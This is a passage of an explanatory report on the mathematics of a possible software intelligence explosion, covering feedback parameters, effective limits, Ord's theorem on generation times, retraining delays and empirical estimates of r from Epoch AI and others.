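The objection assumes that r could take any value in a continuous range, so the chance of its being exactly one is zero. It also assumes that the growth law is a power of A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that if one assumes this form and a random exponent, the conclusion comes mostly from the form. If the form is unknown, other laws have some chance of being right, and some of them produce growth between exponential and hyperbolic. Dalgaard and Kreiner made a related point about national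 economies more than twenty years earlier.

A simple equation shows how a different form can change the result. Suppose software follows

dA/dt = aA + b√A,

with a and b positive. The growth rate is a + b/√A. It falls as A rises, so an observer who measured the feedback at any level of A would put r below one and might predict that progress would fizzle out. But the growth rate never falls below a, and software keeps growing at least exponentially. The equation is linear in the limit, as Jones's general claim requires, and no fixed value of r describes it.

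This way around the knife-edge objection is of limited use for software. Dalgaard and Kreiner's condition concerns an infinitely large stock of knowledge, but for software only the range below the effective limit matters. If that limit is at most sixteen factors of ten away, a growth law that approaches the exponential only after thirty would not help.

Over a finite range, growth can look exponential even if r isn't exactly one. The next table gives the values of r for which the growth rate stays within 10% of its initial value, with fixed compute and λ = 1. The last column gives the probability that r is among those values, for a forecaster who considers every r between 0.5 and 2 equally likely.

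| Doublings of software | Gain in A | Range of r | Chance that r is in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 6% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.985 to 1.014 | 2% |
| 20 | 1 million | 0.992 to 1.007 | 1% |
| 50 | 10^15 | 0.997 to 1.003 | 0.4% |

A range of r values around one therefore gives near-exponential growth, and the width of that range is inversely proportional to the number of doublings the forecast covers. Over three doublings, r = 1.03 gives nearly the same growth as r = 1. Over twenty, near-exponential growth would be a coincidence unless something held r close to one. How likely it is also depends on the range of r values the forecaster considers plausible, and someone with strong evidence that r was near one would assign it a higher probability.

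Temple's argument is weaker for AI software, because an economy's technology takes about 700 years to double twenty times at 2% a year, while software that doubles every six months takes ten years.

The objection also can't show whether r is above or below one. It rules out only r = 1 and leaves the probabilities on either side as they were, so it doesn't by itself support the conclusion that an intelligence explosion is likely or that progress must fizzle out. Solow described both outcomes for capital and chose between them only by looking at evidence. Jones inferred that β was well above zero because research effort had risen while the growth rate stayed level. For software, the choice depends on measurements of λ and β.

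The argument also assumes that r has one fixed value. If r starts above one and falls below it as the easy improvements run out, it must equal one at some moment. This doesn't require a coincidence, but it doesn't produce lasting exponential growth either, because r continues to fall.

### A looser use of the word

People also call a situation a knife-edge when an estimate is so close to a threshold that a small error could change the conclusion. Tadepalli's estimates fit this sense because they fall near one. A forecaster can usually ignore a case that requires r to be exactly one, but if the best estimate of r is close to one, the forecaster has to take the regimes on both sides seriously, because the evidence doesn't show which side r is on.

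Suppose the best estimate of r is exactly 1, with a standard error of 0.15 and normally distributed uncertainty. The most likely single value then gives exponential growth, but there is only about a 4% chance that r is close enough to 1 for the growth rate to stay within 10% of its initial value over twenty doublings. The remaining 96% is split almost equally between growth that speeds up and growth that slows down.

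Small changes in the assumptions can also move such an estimate across the threshold. With λ = 1 and β = 0.95, r is 1.05 and software progress accelerates. If researchers duplicate slightly more of one another's work, so that λ is 0.9, r drops to 0.95 and progress slows down. Two analysts who agree on how quickly ideas get harder to find could still predict opposite regimes because of a difference in λ that few data sets could detect.

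## When the feedback parameter changes as software improves

The growth regimes above assume that r stays constant while software becomes thousands or millions of times more efficient. But r could change as AI takes over more of the research, easy improvements run out, and some parts of an AI system improve faster than others. Software can then pass from one regime to another, so it matters when growth accelerates and for how long.

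### Testing for acceleration at one moment

The growth rate g is dA/dt divided by A. If A rises by 1% and dA/dt rises by more than 1%, g has gone up. Growth is therefore accelerating at a given moment if

d ln(dA/dt) / d ln A > 1.

The left side is an elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when A rises by 1%. With constant exponents it equals 1 + λ − β, or 1 + s, and the test reduces to r > 1. The test also works when the exponents vary, because it uses the elasticity at only one level of A. Subtracting one from the elasticity gives a local value of s, and the local r is above one whenever the local s is positive.

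The simplest reason for r to rise is that AI does a growing share of the research. Suppose a fixed human staff L works alongside AI researchers who can do everything the humans can, so that E = L + cA. If AI does a share w of the work, a 1% rise in A raises research effort by w%, so the local r is w times λ/β. Software crosses the threshold once AI does five sixths of the research if λ/β is 1.2, or about 95% if λ/β is 1.05. Until then the growth rate falls, unless the company keeps hiring people or buying chips.

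The growth rate formula still works if s takes its local value at each step. Each doubling of A multiplies g by 2^s, so the exponents add up over successive doublings. Suppose s is −0.1 for ten doublings, 0.1 for the next twenty and −0.1 for ten more. The growth rate halves, quadruples and halves again, returning to its starting value. It is lowest when r rises through one and highest when r falls back through one. Progress is fastest just as the acceleration ends, so a record pace doesn't show that the acceleration will continue.

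Burtsev proves that if the research frontier is fixed and the strength of the feedback stays bounded, feedback eventually falls back below the threshold. A new research paradigm could move the frontier, however. The local test can't show whether the formula would ever reach infinity, because that depends on the growth law over the whole range of A, as Ord points out.

### Effective limits

With an effective limit on software, growth accelerates temporarily instead of becoming infinite in finite time. If r stays constant until software reaches a limit a million times its starting level, the growth rate rises by a factor of 10^(6s), which is tenfold when λ = 1 and r = 1.2.

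It is more realistic to suppose that improvements become harder to find well before the limit. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden subtract a constant amount from r each time software doubles, and choose the amount so that r reaches zero at the limit. If the limit is N doublings away and r starts at r0, then after n doublings

r = r0 (1 − n/N).

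With λ held constant, the fall in r comes entirely from a rise in the difficulty exponent β, which becomes infinite at the limit. When r falls to one, software has covered a share 1 − 1/r0 of the distance to the limit, measured in doublings. If r0 = 1.2, growth accelerates for only the first sixth of that distance.

Adding up the local values of s to that point gives the peak growth rate:

log2(g_peak / g0) = λ N [1 − (1 + ln r0) / r0].

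The table applies this formula with λ = 1 and treats the decline in r as smooth. It shows growth rates as multiples of the starting rate.

| Starting r | Share of the distance covered when r falls to one | Growth rate at a limit 6 factors of ten away, if r is constant | Peak growth rate if r falls, limit 6 factors away | Peak growth rate if r falls, limit 16 factors away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5% | 1.9 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
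| 1.2 | 17% | 10 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 100 | 2.4 | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 1,000 | 8.3 | 285 |

When r starts close to one, a gradual decline in r removes nearly all of the acceleration. With a starting r of 1.2 and a limit six orders of magnitude away, the growth rate rises by about 23% instead of tenfold. The next table shows A as a multiple of its starting value in the worked example, where software initially doubles every six months.

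| Years | r stays at 1.2, no limit | r falls from 1.2, limit 16 factors of ten away | r falls from 1.2, limit 6 factors of ten away | r stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4 |
| 2 | 41 | 33 | 25 | 16 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 330 | 110 | 64 |
| 4 | 5.3 million | 3,400 | 320 | 256 |

With the nearer limit, the doubling time falls from 6 months to 4.9 months by year 1.5, is back at 6 months by year 2.7, and reaches 9.4 months by year 4. Software takes 5.8 years to become a thousand times as efficient, compared with 5 years under exponential growth, even though r started above one. Ord compares this kind of path to an S-curve, in which exponential growth turns out to be the first part of a rise that levels off.

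#### How far away the limit is

Davidson and Houlden derive their range of 6 to 16 factors of ten, with a median of 11, by comparing AI training with learning in the human brain. A lifetime of human learning takes an estimated 10^24 computing operations, and they assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10^28. If that AI performs as well as a human expert, its training is four factors of ten less efficient than human learning, or two to six after allowing for uncertainty.

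Davidson and Houlden then ask how much better than the brain a learning system could be. One result for language models suggests training on about 20 pieces of text data per parameter. The brain has around 10^14 synapses but takes in perhaps 10^9 pieces of data over thirty years, so by that standard it learns from far too little data. They estimate that correcting this could cut training compute by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Human experts also spend only part of their time learning what their job requires, which suggests a further factor of at least 3 to 10, and better teaching material and learning algorithms could add more. But the rules for language models may not apply to brains.

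#### What the simulations show

Davidson and Houlden simulate many combinations of assumptions, with starting values of r between 0.4 and 3.6 and a median of 1.2. They find roughly a 60% chance that software feedback compresses more than three years of overall AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years into one. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so software alone would have to make six years of progress to match three years of overall progress.

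Much of this speed-up occurs before the feedback loop takes effect. In the simulations, full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster than its recent pace, with a median of 8, because it multiplies the research workforce. The later acceleration is weak at the median values. Davidson and Houlden assume that duplicated work and the need for experimental compute together reduce λ to about 0.3. With r = 1.2 and a limit 11 factors of ten away, the formula for the peak then puts growth only about 12% above its rate just after full automation. The dramatic outcomes come mostly from simulations with a large initial speed-up, a high starting r or a distant limit.

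The decline in r also lowers the estimate of r at full automation. The estimate for current software is 1.7, but r falls with the progress that AI companies will make before then. If the limit is ten tenfold improvements away, r falls by 0.17 with each one, or by about 0.5 by 2030, which leaves 1.2. In a variant of the simulation that begins before full automation, the median starting r is 1.7 and the limit is three tenfold improvements further away. The chance of compressing ten years of progress into one is 32% in this variant, up from 17%.

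Davidson and Houlden say that the assumption of a steady decline in r could be very wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen much sooner if further gains required huge experiments that the available chips couldn't run. They might also stay near their current value until software is within a factor of ten of the limit. In that case, the constant-r column of the first table is closer to the truth, so how r declines matters as much as where the limit is.

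### Growth spurts

A limit on one part of the software can slow overall improvement even while other parts still have plenty of room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some algorithms than with others. They argue that this would produce "growth spurts", periods of acceleration that end when the lagging algorithms hold back overall improvement.

Their example has two processes that an AI system must both run, with compute costs that add up:

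1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2.

A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes, and AI speeds up research only on the second. A 1% rise in A2 raises overall efficiency by about 1% times the second process's share of total compute. As A2 improves, that share shrinks toward zero. If the second process initially uses 90% of the compute, even making it infinitely efficient would make the whole system only ten times as efficient.

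The second process's falling share of the cost weakens the loop in two places. Each gain in A2 adds less to A, and the smaller gain in A adds less to the research effort that improves A2. Suppose that λ = 1, research effort is proportional to A, and r would be 2 if there were only the second process. Overall growth accelerates only while the second process accounts for more than three quarters of the cost. If its share starts at 90%, it reaches three quarters when A2 has tripled and A has risen 2.5-fold. The overall growth rate is then 20% above its starting value, and afterwards it falls toward zero. Without the first process, the same gain in A would have raised the growth rate by 58%.

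The spurt could resume if AI began to improve the first process too. Progress might then come as a series of spurts, and measuring r during any one of them would overstate its long-run value.

The second cause of spurts that Cunningham and colleagues give is that some algorithms start close to a natural limit. If the code for a model's basic calculations already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, researchers can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new architecture. If so, the first large gains from automated research may come from the areas with the least room to improve. They present this as reasoning from first principles and call for data on which algorithms benefit most.

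Scarce inputs can similarly weaken the loop if more AI labour can't replace them. Besides compute, Cunningham and colleagues name high-quality data and human researchers, who may have to choose research directions if AI lacks the judgement to do so.

Algorithmic progress can also accelerate without AI's other abilities doing the same. The feedback loop needs only the skills that help AI improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. If a lack of data holds back broader skills, algorithmic progress could accelerate while AI's effect on the economy grows much more slowly.

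### Partial automation

Tadepalli questions the plain feedback equation's assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Taken literally, this assumption implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that all contribute to the result, and lets AI perform only some of them.

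Better technology helps in two ways. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. Efficiency, ν, is the research output that a unit of compute supplies on those tasks. If AI writes better code at the same cost, this counts as a gain in efficiency, because the task was already within its reach. Both depend on an underlying level of technology, which takes the place of A in the law of motion:

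1 − α = A^(−μ) and ν = c A^η.

A 1% rise in A shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ% and raises the output of AI researchers by η%. The number of human researchers, L, and the stock of compute stay fixed. X, the amount of AI labour measured in human researchers, equals compute times ν.

Tadepalli assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, lies between zero and one, so neglected tasks hold back the rest. At σ = ½, for example, the formula for total research capacity is

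R = 1 / (α²/X + (1 − α)²/L),

provided AI labour is plentiful enough that all the humans work on tasks AI can't do. The two terms in the bracket are the drag from AI's tasks and the drag from human tasks, and the larger one dominates.

#### Why neither margin can replace the other

Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and AI can do half the tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, the laboratory does only as much research as 400 humans would. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit rises to 10,000 humans. Efficiency gains alone therefore cannot push research past a limit that only new capabilities can raise. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed that slowly improving activities take up a growing share of an economy's costs.

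If AI can do every task but the chips supply only as much labour as 1,000 researchers, the laboratory's capacity is at most 1,100. New capabilities spread the same AI labour over more tasks but don't increase the amount of labour. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of AI researchers. In Jones's theory, a constant population can't sustain exponential growth.

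Each margin has its own return, in place of the single r:

r_E = λη / β for efficiency, and r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) for capability.

The efficiency return is the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling imposed by human-only tasks doubles for the same increase in research. The capability return rises with σ because a shortage of human labour matters less when other tasks can make up for it.

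#### Why the smaller return decides

The local r is approximately a weighted average of the two returns. The weights are the shares of the total drag that come from AI's tasks and from human tasks, and they change as A rises. If the capability return is higher, the human-only tasks shrink so fast that AI labour becomes the scarce input, and r moves toward the efficiency return. If the efficiency return is higher, AI labour becomes abundant and the human-only tasks limit progress, so r moves toward the capability return. In both cases the weight shifts toward the smaller return, which determines the long-run growth regime. Growth accelerates indefinitely only if both returns are above one. If the smaller one is exactly one, the growth rate settles at a positive constant.

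Growth can take a long time to reach its long-run behaviour. The next table uses an efficiency return of 0.8 and a capability return of 2, with λ = β = 1 and σ = ½. At the start, AI can do half the tasks and supplies 200 times as much labour as humans do. The table gives growth rates as multiples of the starting rate.

| Gain in A | Share of tasks AI can do | Local r | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
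| 1 | 50% | 1.98 | 1 |
| 10 | 95% | 1.71 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 0.99 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 0.81 | 12 |
| 1 million | 99.99995% | 0.80 | 3.2 |

The smaller return is below one, so this is not an intelligence explosion by Tadepalli's definition. Yet the growth rate rises seventeenfold before it starts to fall, and after a million-fold gain it is still three times its starting value. The temporary acceleration could matter more than the eventual slowdown to anyone living through it. A researcher who measured r at the start would get almost exactly 2 and might predict a blow-up.

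Tadepalli's estimates make efficiency the more likely bottleneck, which is the pattern in this table. The model treats compute only as a way to run AI researchers, so it can't show whether a lack of experiments would stop the acceleration. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only more efficient at that task, so it leaves out explosions driven by superhuman judgement. Because some tasks always remain for humans in the model, Tadepalli considers it unsuitable for studying full automation, which Davidson and Houlden simulate.

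## Faster than exponential growth without a blow-up date

With r constant and compute fixed, any faster-than-exponential growth in the feedback equation reaches infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Toby Ord argues that accelerating and blowing up are separate properties, a distinction the equation obscures. Software can improve faster than any exponential and still have finite efficiency at every date. Ord thinks an explosion is more likely to take this form, because each trip round the feedback loop takes time.

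### The general condition for a blow-up

Suppose the speed of improvement is any positive function of software efficiency, dA/dt = f(A). The sum that gave the time to a million-fold gain, continued to infinity, gives the blow-up date:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A0 to infinity.

A becomes infinite at t* if this integral is finite, and otherwise stays finite at every date. Mathematicians call this criterion Osgood's test (*A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations*, 2010), and Ord calls it the blow-up condition.

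Growth faster than every exponential requires less than a finite-time blow-up does, only that the growth rate, f(A)/A, rise without limit as A increases. In the feedback equation f is a power of A, kA^(1+s), and both conditions hold exactly when s is above zero. A model restricted to powers of A therefore can't produce growth that is faster than every exponential but never blows up in finite time.

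The simplest function that does so is f(A) = A ln A. The growth rate is then ln A, which means that

d(ln A)/dt = ln A, and A(t) = A0^(e^t) for A0 above 1.

The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A grows as a double exponential. The integral of 1/(A ln A) is ln ln A, which increases very slowly but without limit, so there is no blow-up date. Steadily growing compute produces the same kind of curve at r = 1, but here the acceleration comes from the software alone.

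The worked example compares two kinds of growth that both start at two doublings of software a year. In the first, r = 1.2 and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 1.12. In the second, each doubling adds a fixed 0.23 doublings a year to the growth rate. This is the A ln A law with a constant added so that growth doesn't start at zero when A is 1.

| Years | Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 1.12 | Each doubling adds 0.23 doublings a year |
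|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 41 | 34 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 4 | 5.3 million | 9,100 |
| 5 | infinite since year 4.3 | 460,000 |
| 6 | infinite since year 4.3 | 66 million |

In the right-hand column, the growth rate doubles every three years forever. The local value of r (with λ = 1) starts at 1.2, falls to 1.09 after three years and to 1.04 after six, and never reaches one. An r above one at every level of software is therefore not enough for a blow-up, because r must stay far enough above one for the integral to be finite.

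Ord gives one way in which A ln A could arise, where A is the number of AI researchers. If researchers benefit slightly from one another's work, so that each one's contribution is proportional to ln A, their total contribution is proportional to A ln A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had already preferred this form to powers above one, partly because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But Ord concedes that only a narrow set of functions gives this kind of growth, and that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily move the growth law outside that set. He says the possibility would matter little if rounds of the loop took no time.

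The test is also a poor guide to how fast a function grows over a range that matters. For example, A ln A is larger than A^1.01 until A reaches about 10^281, even though only A^1.01 gives a blow-up. The function e^A also gives one, but A rises so late that, with time in years, it has reached only about 14 half a minute before the blow-up.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) had already applied the same integral to AI in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. They distinguish capability that becomes infinite at a finite date from very fast growth that becomes infinite only in the limit of infinite time. They propose using power caps and throughput limits to hold the speed of improvement below a function for which this integral diverges, which would rule out a blow-up. Growth under such a cap could still be faster than exponential, since A ln A meets the condition.

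Jafari and colleagues also recommend using a moving window of measurements to track how steeply the speed of improvement rises with capability. Ord regards a steep slope as only limited evidence for an explosion. In his example, a capability grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date.

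### Rounds of fixed length

The feedback equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI company improves its systems in steps, because a better method helps with further research only once a new or updated model includes it. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel back to the microphone. These steps are too short to hear, so a continuous equation describes the noise well enough, but some steps in AI research last months or years.

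Let A_n be software efficiency after n rounds of the loop, and let each round add f(A_n):

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n).

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10^13. The number of digits roughly doubles each round. In the continuous version, where dA/dt = A², A becomes infinite after one unit of time. The stepwise version has only reached 2 by then.

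If every round takes the same time, no choice of f can produce a blow-up, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if the rounds get shorter but always last at least some fixed minimum time.

A shrinking doubling time is easy to mistake for a shrinking generation time, which is the length of a round. If each round in the example above takes three months, the first doubling takes three months. In the sixth round, A doubles about 22 times, or once every four days. The doubling time approaches zero while the generation time stays at three months. The feedback equation blows up because its doubling times shrink to zero. Ord argues that shrinking doubling times alone can't cause a blow-up in a loop made of steps.

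A delay in a continuous equation has the same effect. Suppose research today uses the software of six months ago. Progress over the next six months then depends only on software that already exists, so it is finite. The same is true of each later six-month period. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay D removes the blow-up in their delayed model for every value of r, and that the version with randomly timed improvements doesn't explode either. In their formula for r above one, ln ln A eventually rises by ln r in each period D, so the number of doublings so far is multiplied by about r in each period. With r = 1.2 and a delay of six months, the number of doublings itself doubles about every 1.9 years, which is as fast as a small lead can double in Burtsev's model with the same delay.

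So r = 1 remains the border between growth that slows and growth that speeds up, but with the delay, the formula no longer becomes infinite at a finite date.

### Ord's theorem

Ord then lets the rounds vary in length. If T_n is the length of the nth round, A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The lengths T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, because infinitely many steps then fit into a finite time.
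- A_n grows without bound as the number of rounds increases.

The proof has three cases. If the lengths have no finite total, only finitely many rounds end before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If A_n has an upper bound, A never exceeds it, even after infinitely many rounds. If the lengths have a finite total and A_n has no upper bound, infinitely many rounds end before the date given by that total, and A passes every finite level by then.

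Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord gives two extreme cases. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of the time of the first round, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so there is no blow-up. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of the time of the first and adds only 1/n to A. The total time is finite, but the additions to A still sum to infinity, so A becomes infinite in a finite time.

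These cases also show that the classification can be a poor guide to speed. If A starts at 1, the process without a blow-up passes 10^600 after four rounds, which together take 2.1 times as long as the first round. The process with a blow-up becomes infinite after about 100 times the length of the first round, and one first-round length before then, A has reached only about 460.

#### Solomonoff's example

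Solomonoff's model, in which AI researchers think faster as computers improve and each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last, meets both conditions. The lengths of the rounds have a finite total:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Computing speed doubles in every round and becomes infinite at year 4. Solomonoff used a differential equation, but Ord points out that the model works equally well in discrete steps, because faster thinking makes each round shorter than the last.

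The Zeno condition is demanding. In the model, computers are 1,024 times as fast after ten rounds, and the next doubling, including the design and manufacture of new chips, has to take 17 hours. If no round could take less than a year, computer speed would double every year from the second round onwards, so growth would be exponential and computers would be only 8 times as fast at year 4.

The roboticist Hans Moravec found that infinitely many rounds can take a finite total time even if the speed doesn't double every round. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on of the first one's length, and the total is finite. With a first round of two years, the total is about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total is infinite.

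Solomonoff's researchers finish sooner because each of them works faster. The feedback equation usually describes a larger number of researchers instead, and a larger workforce can make bigger gains in each round without necessarily shortening the round. Near the blow-up date, the equation also requires doublings that take hours, as the 20th doubling does in Eth and Davidson's toy model. For that to happen, the loop has to complete a round within hours or gain many doublings per round.

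### The path Ord expects

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. In his examples, a loop takes decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, months for a better way to train a model from scratch, and seconds for changes to the software around a model. The fastest loops involve only a small part of what makes AI research better. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffolding might improve for a while, but Ord doubts it could go far while the underlying model stayed the same.

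If the generation time has a minimum, Ord finds the following path plausible:

1. Software grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate climbs.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter. Software grows exponentially again, but much faster than before.
4. Software approaches its limit and levels off.

Suppose, for example, each round doubles software efficiency, the first round takes six months and each later one is 10% shorter. With no minimum round length, the rounds add up to 60 months, and A becomes infinite after five years. With a minimum of one month, the rounds stop shortening after about four years, when software is roughly 260,000 times as efficient as at the start. Efficiency then doubles every month.

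The second exponential phase depends on Ord's explicit assumption that each round multiplies A by a constant factor. This corresponds to r = 1 in the feedback equation, so the knife-edge objection applies here too. If the growing number of AI researchers outweighed the rising difficulty of research, each round would bring more doublings than the last, and growth would remain faster than exponential after the rounds stopped shortening. If difficulty rose faster, growth would slow before software came near its limit. Ord notes that other gains per round are possible and that the path would still have distinct phases. The weaker claim that a minimum generation time prevents a blow-up doesn't need the constant-factor assumption.

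### Retraining and the case for the continuous equation

Training a new model from scratch is one of the slowest steps in the loop. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as an objection to the continuous equation and concludes that retraining delays the acceleration but doesn't stop it. The piece describes itself as a rough research note.

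Its first argument is about how companies use gains in training efficiency. They normally train a smarter model, but they could instead train an equally smart one with half the compute, which takes half the time if the work can run in parallel. In the note's central estimate, software has to double about five times before the pace of research doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, a company must also halve the training time, which requires a sixth doubling. In the feedback equation with λ = 1, the extra doubling lowers r from 1.25 to 1.2. In the worked example, it delays the blow-up from 3.6 years to 4.3, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is much larger in an extreme case where a single doubling would have been enough, because retraining raises the requirement to two.

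Forethought also compares two spreadsheet models. In one, the company applies every better algorithm immediately. In the other, it spends half its compute on research and half on continuous retraining, starting from an AI model that took 100 days to train. When three doublings of software are enough to double the pace of research, the first spreadsheet model reaches infinity after 5 months and the second after 16. With an initial training run of 30 days, the second takes 10 months. The delays are longer than the first argument suggests because the spreadsheets start from a sudden automation of research, before companies have had time to shorten their training runs.

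The model with retraining still reaches infinity because it sets no minimum time for better algorithms to feed into a better model, and so assumes the shrinking rounds that Ord's theorem requires. The note also warns that retraining could slow progress much more if training can't run in parallel to that extent. Ord mentions that Eth and Davidson discussed AI systems that make their own training faster in each generation. The Zeno condition could hold if those gains continued, but Eth and Davidson don't suggest that they could continue indefinitely. The two sides therefore agree about the mechanism, but Forethought emphasizes how far training times could fall and Ord emphasizes what happens when they stop falling.

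Another reply is that some improvements don't require a training run. Better prompts, tools and methods for running a model can go into use quickly, and Forethought leaves them out of its retraining estimates. If some of the feedback has no delay, the proof for a fixed delay doesn't apply.

The mathematics of delays supports this reply up to a point. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, studies equations in which growth depends on a weighted average of the whole past, with more weight on recent times. In one example, the speed of growth is this average raised to a power p, and the solution becomes infinite at a finite date if p is above one. This matches the feedback equation with β = 1 and λ = p, so the threshold is again r = 1. Applying Ichida's criterion to other values of λ and β gives the same threshold. A blow-up is therefore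 possible even with an average delay of six months, but only if some improvements feed back with delays arbitrarily close to zero. If every improvement takes at least a minute to come into use, the fixed-delay argument applies again.

A one-minute minimum would hardly matter in practice, and this is the best defence of the continuous equation. It is a good approximation as long as rounds are much shorter than the current doubling time. In the feedback equation the doubling time falls to the length of a round, T, once software has improved by a factor of

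(initial doubling time / T)^(1/s).

In the worked example, with r = 1.2, this factor is 64 for three-month rounds, about 47,000 for one-month rounds and about 4 × 10^13 for one-day rounds. With r = 2, it is only 4, 36 and about 33,000 for the same rounds. So the equation becomes unreliable soonest when acceleration is fastest, which agrees with Forethought's finding that retraining makes the most difference in that case.

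### When the difference matters

Real software has an effective limit, which *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts 6 to 16 factors of ten away, so A wouldn't become infinite even if rounds took no time. A minimum generation time matters in practice if the rounds stop shortening well before software reaches that limit. The next table gives the number of months needed to reach the limit in the earlier example, where each round doubles software and is 10% shorter than the last.

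| Distance to the limit | No minimum round | Minimum of one month | Minimum of three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 factors of ten | 53 | 53 | 70 |
| 11 factors of ten | 59 | 70 | 120 |
| 16 factors of ten | 60 | 86 | 170 |

With the nearest limit, a one-month minimum makes no visible difference, because software reaches that limit just as the rounds shrink to a month. With the furthest limit, it adds more than two years, and a three-month minimum adds about nine. A minimum also lowers the top speed. With 16 factors of ten to go, the last doubling takes a month with a one-month minimum and about 16 hours with none. The minimum therefore affects forecasts of how suddenly an explosion would end much more than forecasts of when software first becomes a thousand times as efficient.

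The table treats software as a single loop. If a company can make most of the gains through prompts, tools and cheaper ways of running models, the relevant minimum could be days, and the left-hand column would be roughly right. If large gains require new models trained from scratch, the relevant minimum is the shortest useful training run plus testing time. Forethought put the training of a leading model at about three months in 2025, and the gap between major releases at one to two years. How far automated research could shorten either is uncertain.

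Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal of Ord's argument so far. Li and colleagues cite it, and their result on fixed delays supports it for the feedback equation. It is less settled whether the argument's conclusion is reassuring, and Ord says it isn't. If automated research were only ten times faster, with no further acceleration, it would still make a decade of progress at the human pace in a year. He suggests that regulators could require the leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from problems with checkable answers. A company could supply those figures without estimating r, and a steady fall in them would mean that the growth rate was rising for the reason that matters most in his theorem.

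## Estimating which side of one software research is on

A minimum generation time can rule out a blow-up, but r = 1 still separates accelerating from slowing software progress. No fully automated laboratory exists yet, so researchers estimate r from years in which people did most of the work, and assume that automated researchers would face the same diminishing returns.

On a steady growth path, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli uses this ratio, as do Cunningham and colleagues. Much of the disagreement about r comes from what analysts count as software progress and as research effort.

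### Estimates from past progress

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated r for five kinds of software. The table gives the central values.

| Software | What became more efficient | Measure of effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess engine) | Playing strength for a given computing time | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (an optimisation method) | Solving problems | Authors of relevant papers | 1.1 |
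| Computer vision | Training | Authors of relevant papers | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Use of training data | Authors of relevant papers | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (programs for logic problems) | Solving problems | Authors of relevant papers | 3.5 |

Stockfish has by far the best data. Its developers estimate how much each update raises the engine's playing strength, and Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. The resulting estimate is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so if the errors are normally distributed, there is about a 13% chance that the true value is above the threshold of one. This is weak evidence for slowing growth in chess engines. It is weaker still for AI because, as Eth and Davidson note, the chess algorithms in the study don't rely on deep learning, the method behind current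 AI systems.

For each of the other four domains, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress over several years. It started from a broad range of plausible values for r and updated that range using that average. All four medians are above one, but none significantly, and a single data point can't show whether the law of motion fits. Epoch AI therefore gave Stockfish the most weight.

The data for two of the four domains also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The feedback loop depends on software that runs more AI researchers on the same chips, but the vision data measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement-learning data measure how many examples a system needs. For the American economy as a whole, Epoch AI's replication gave a median of 0.25, below the 0.32 found by earlier researchers. Epoch AI concluded that the data were consistent with a software singularity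 but weren't strong evidence for one.

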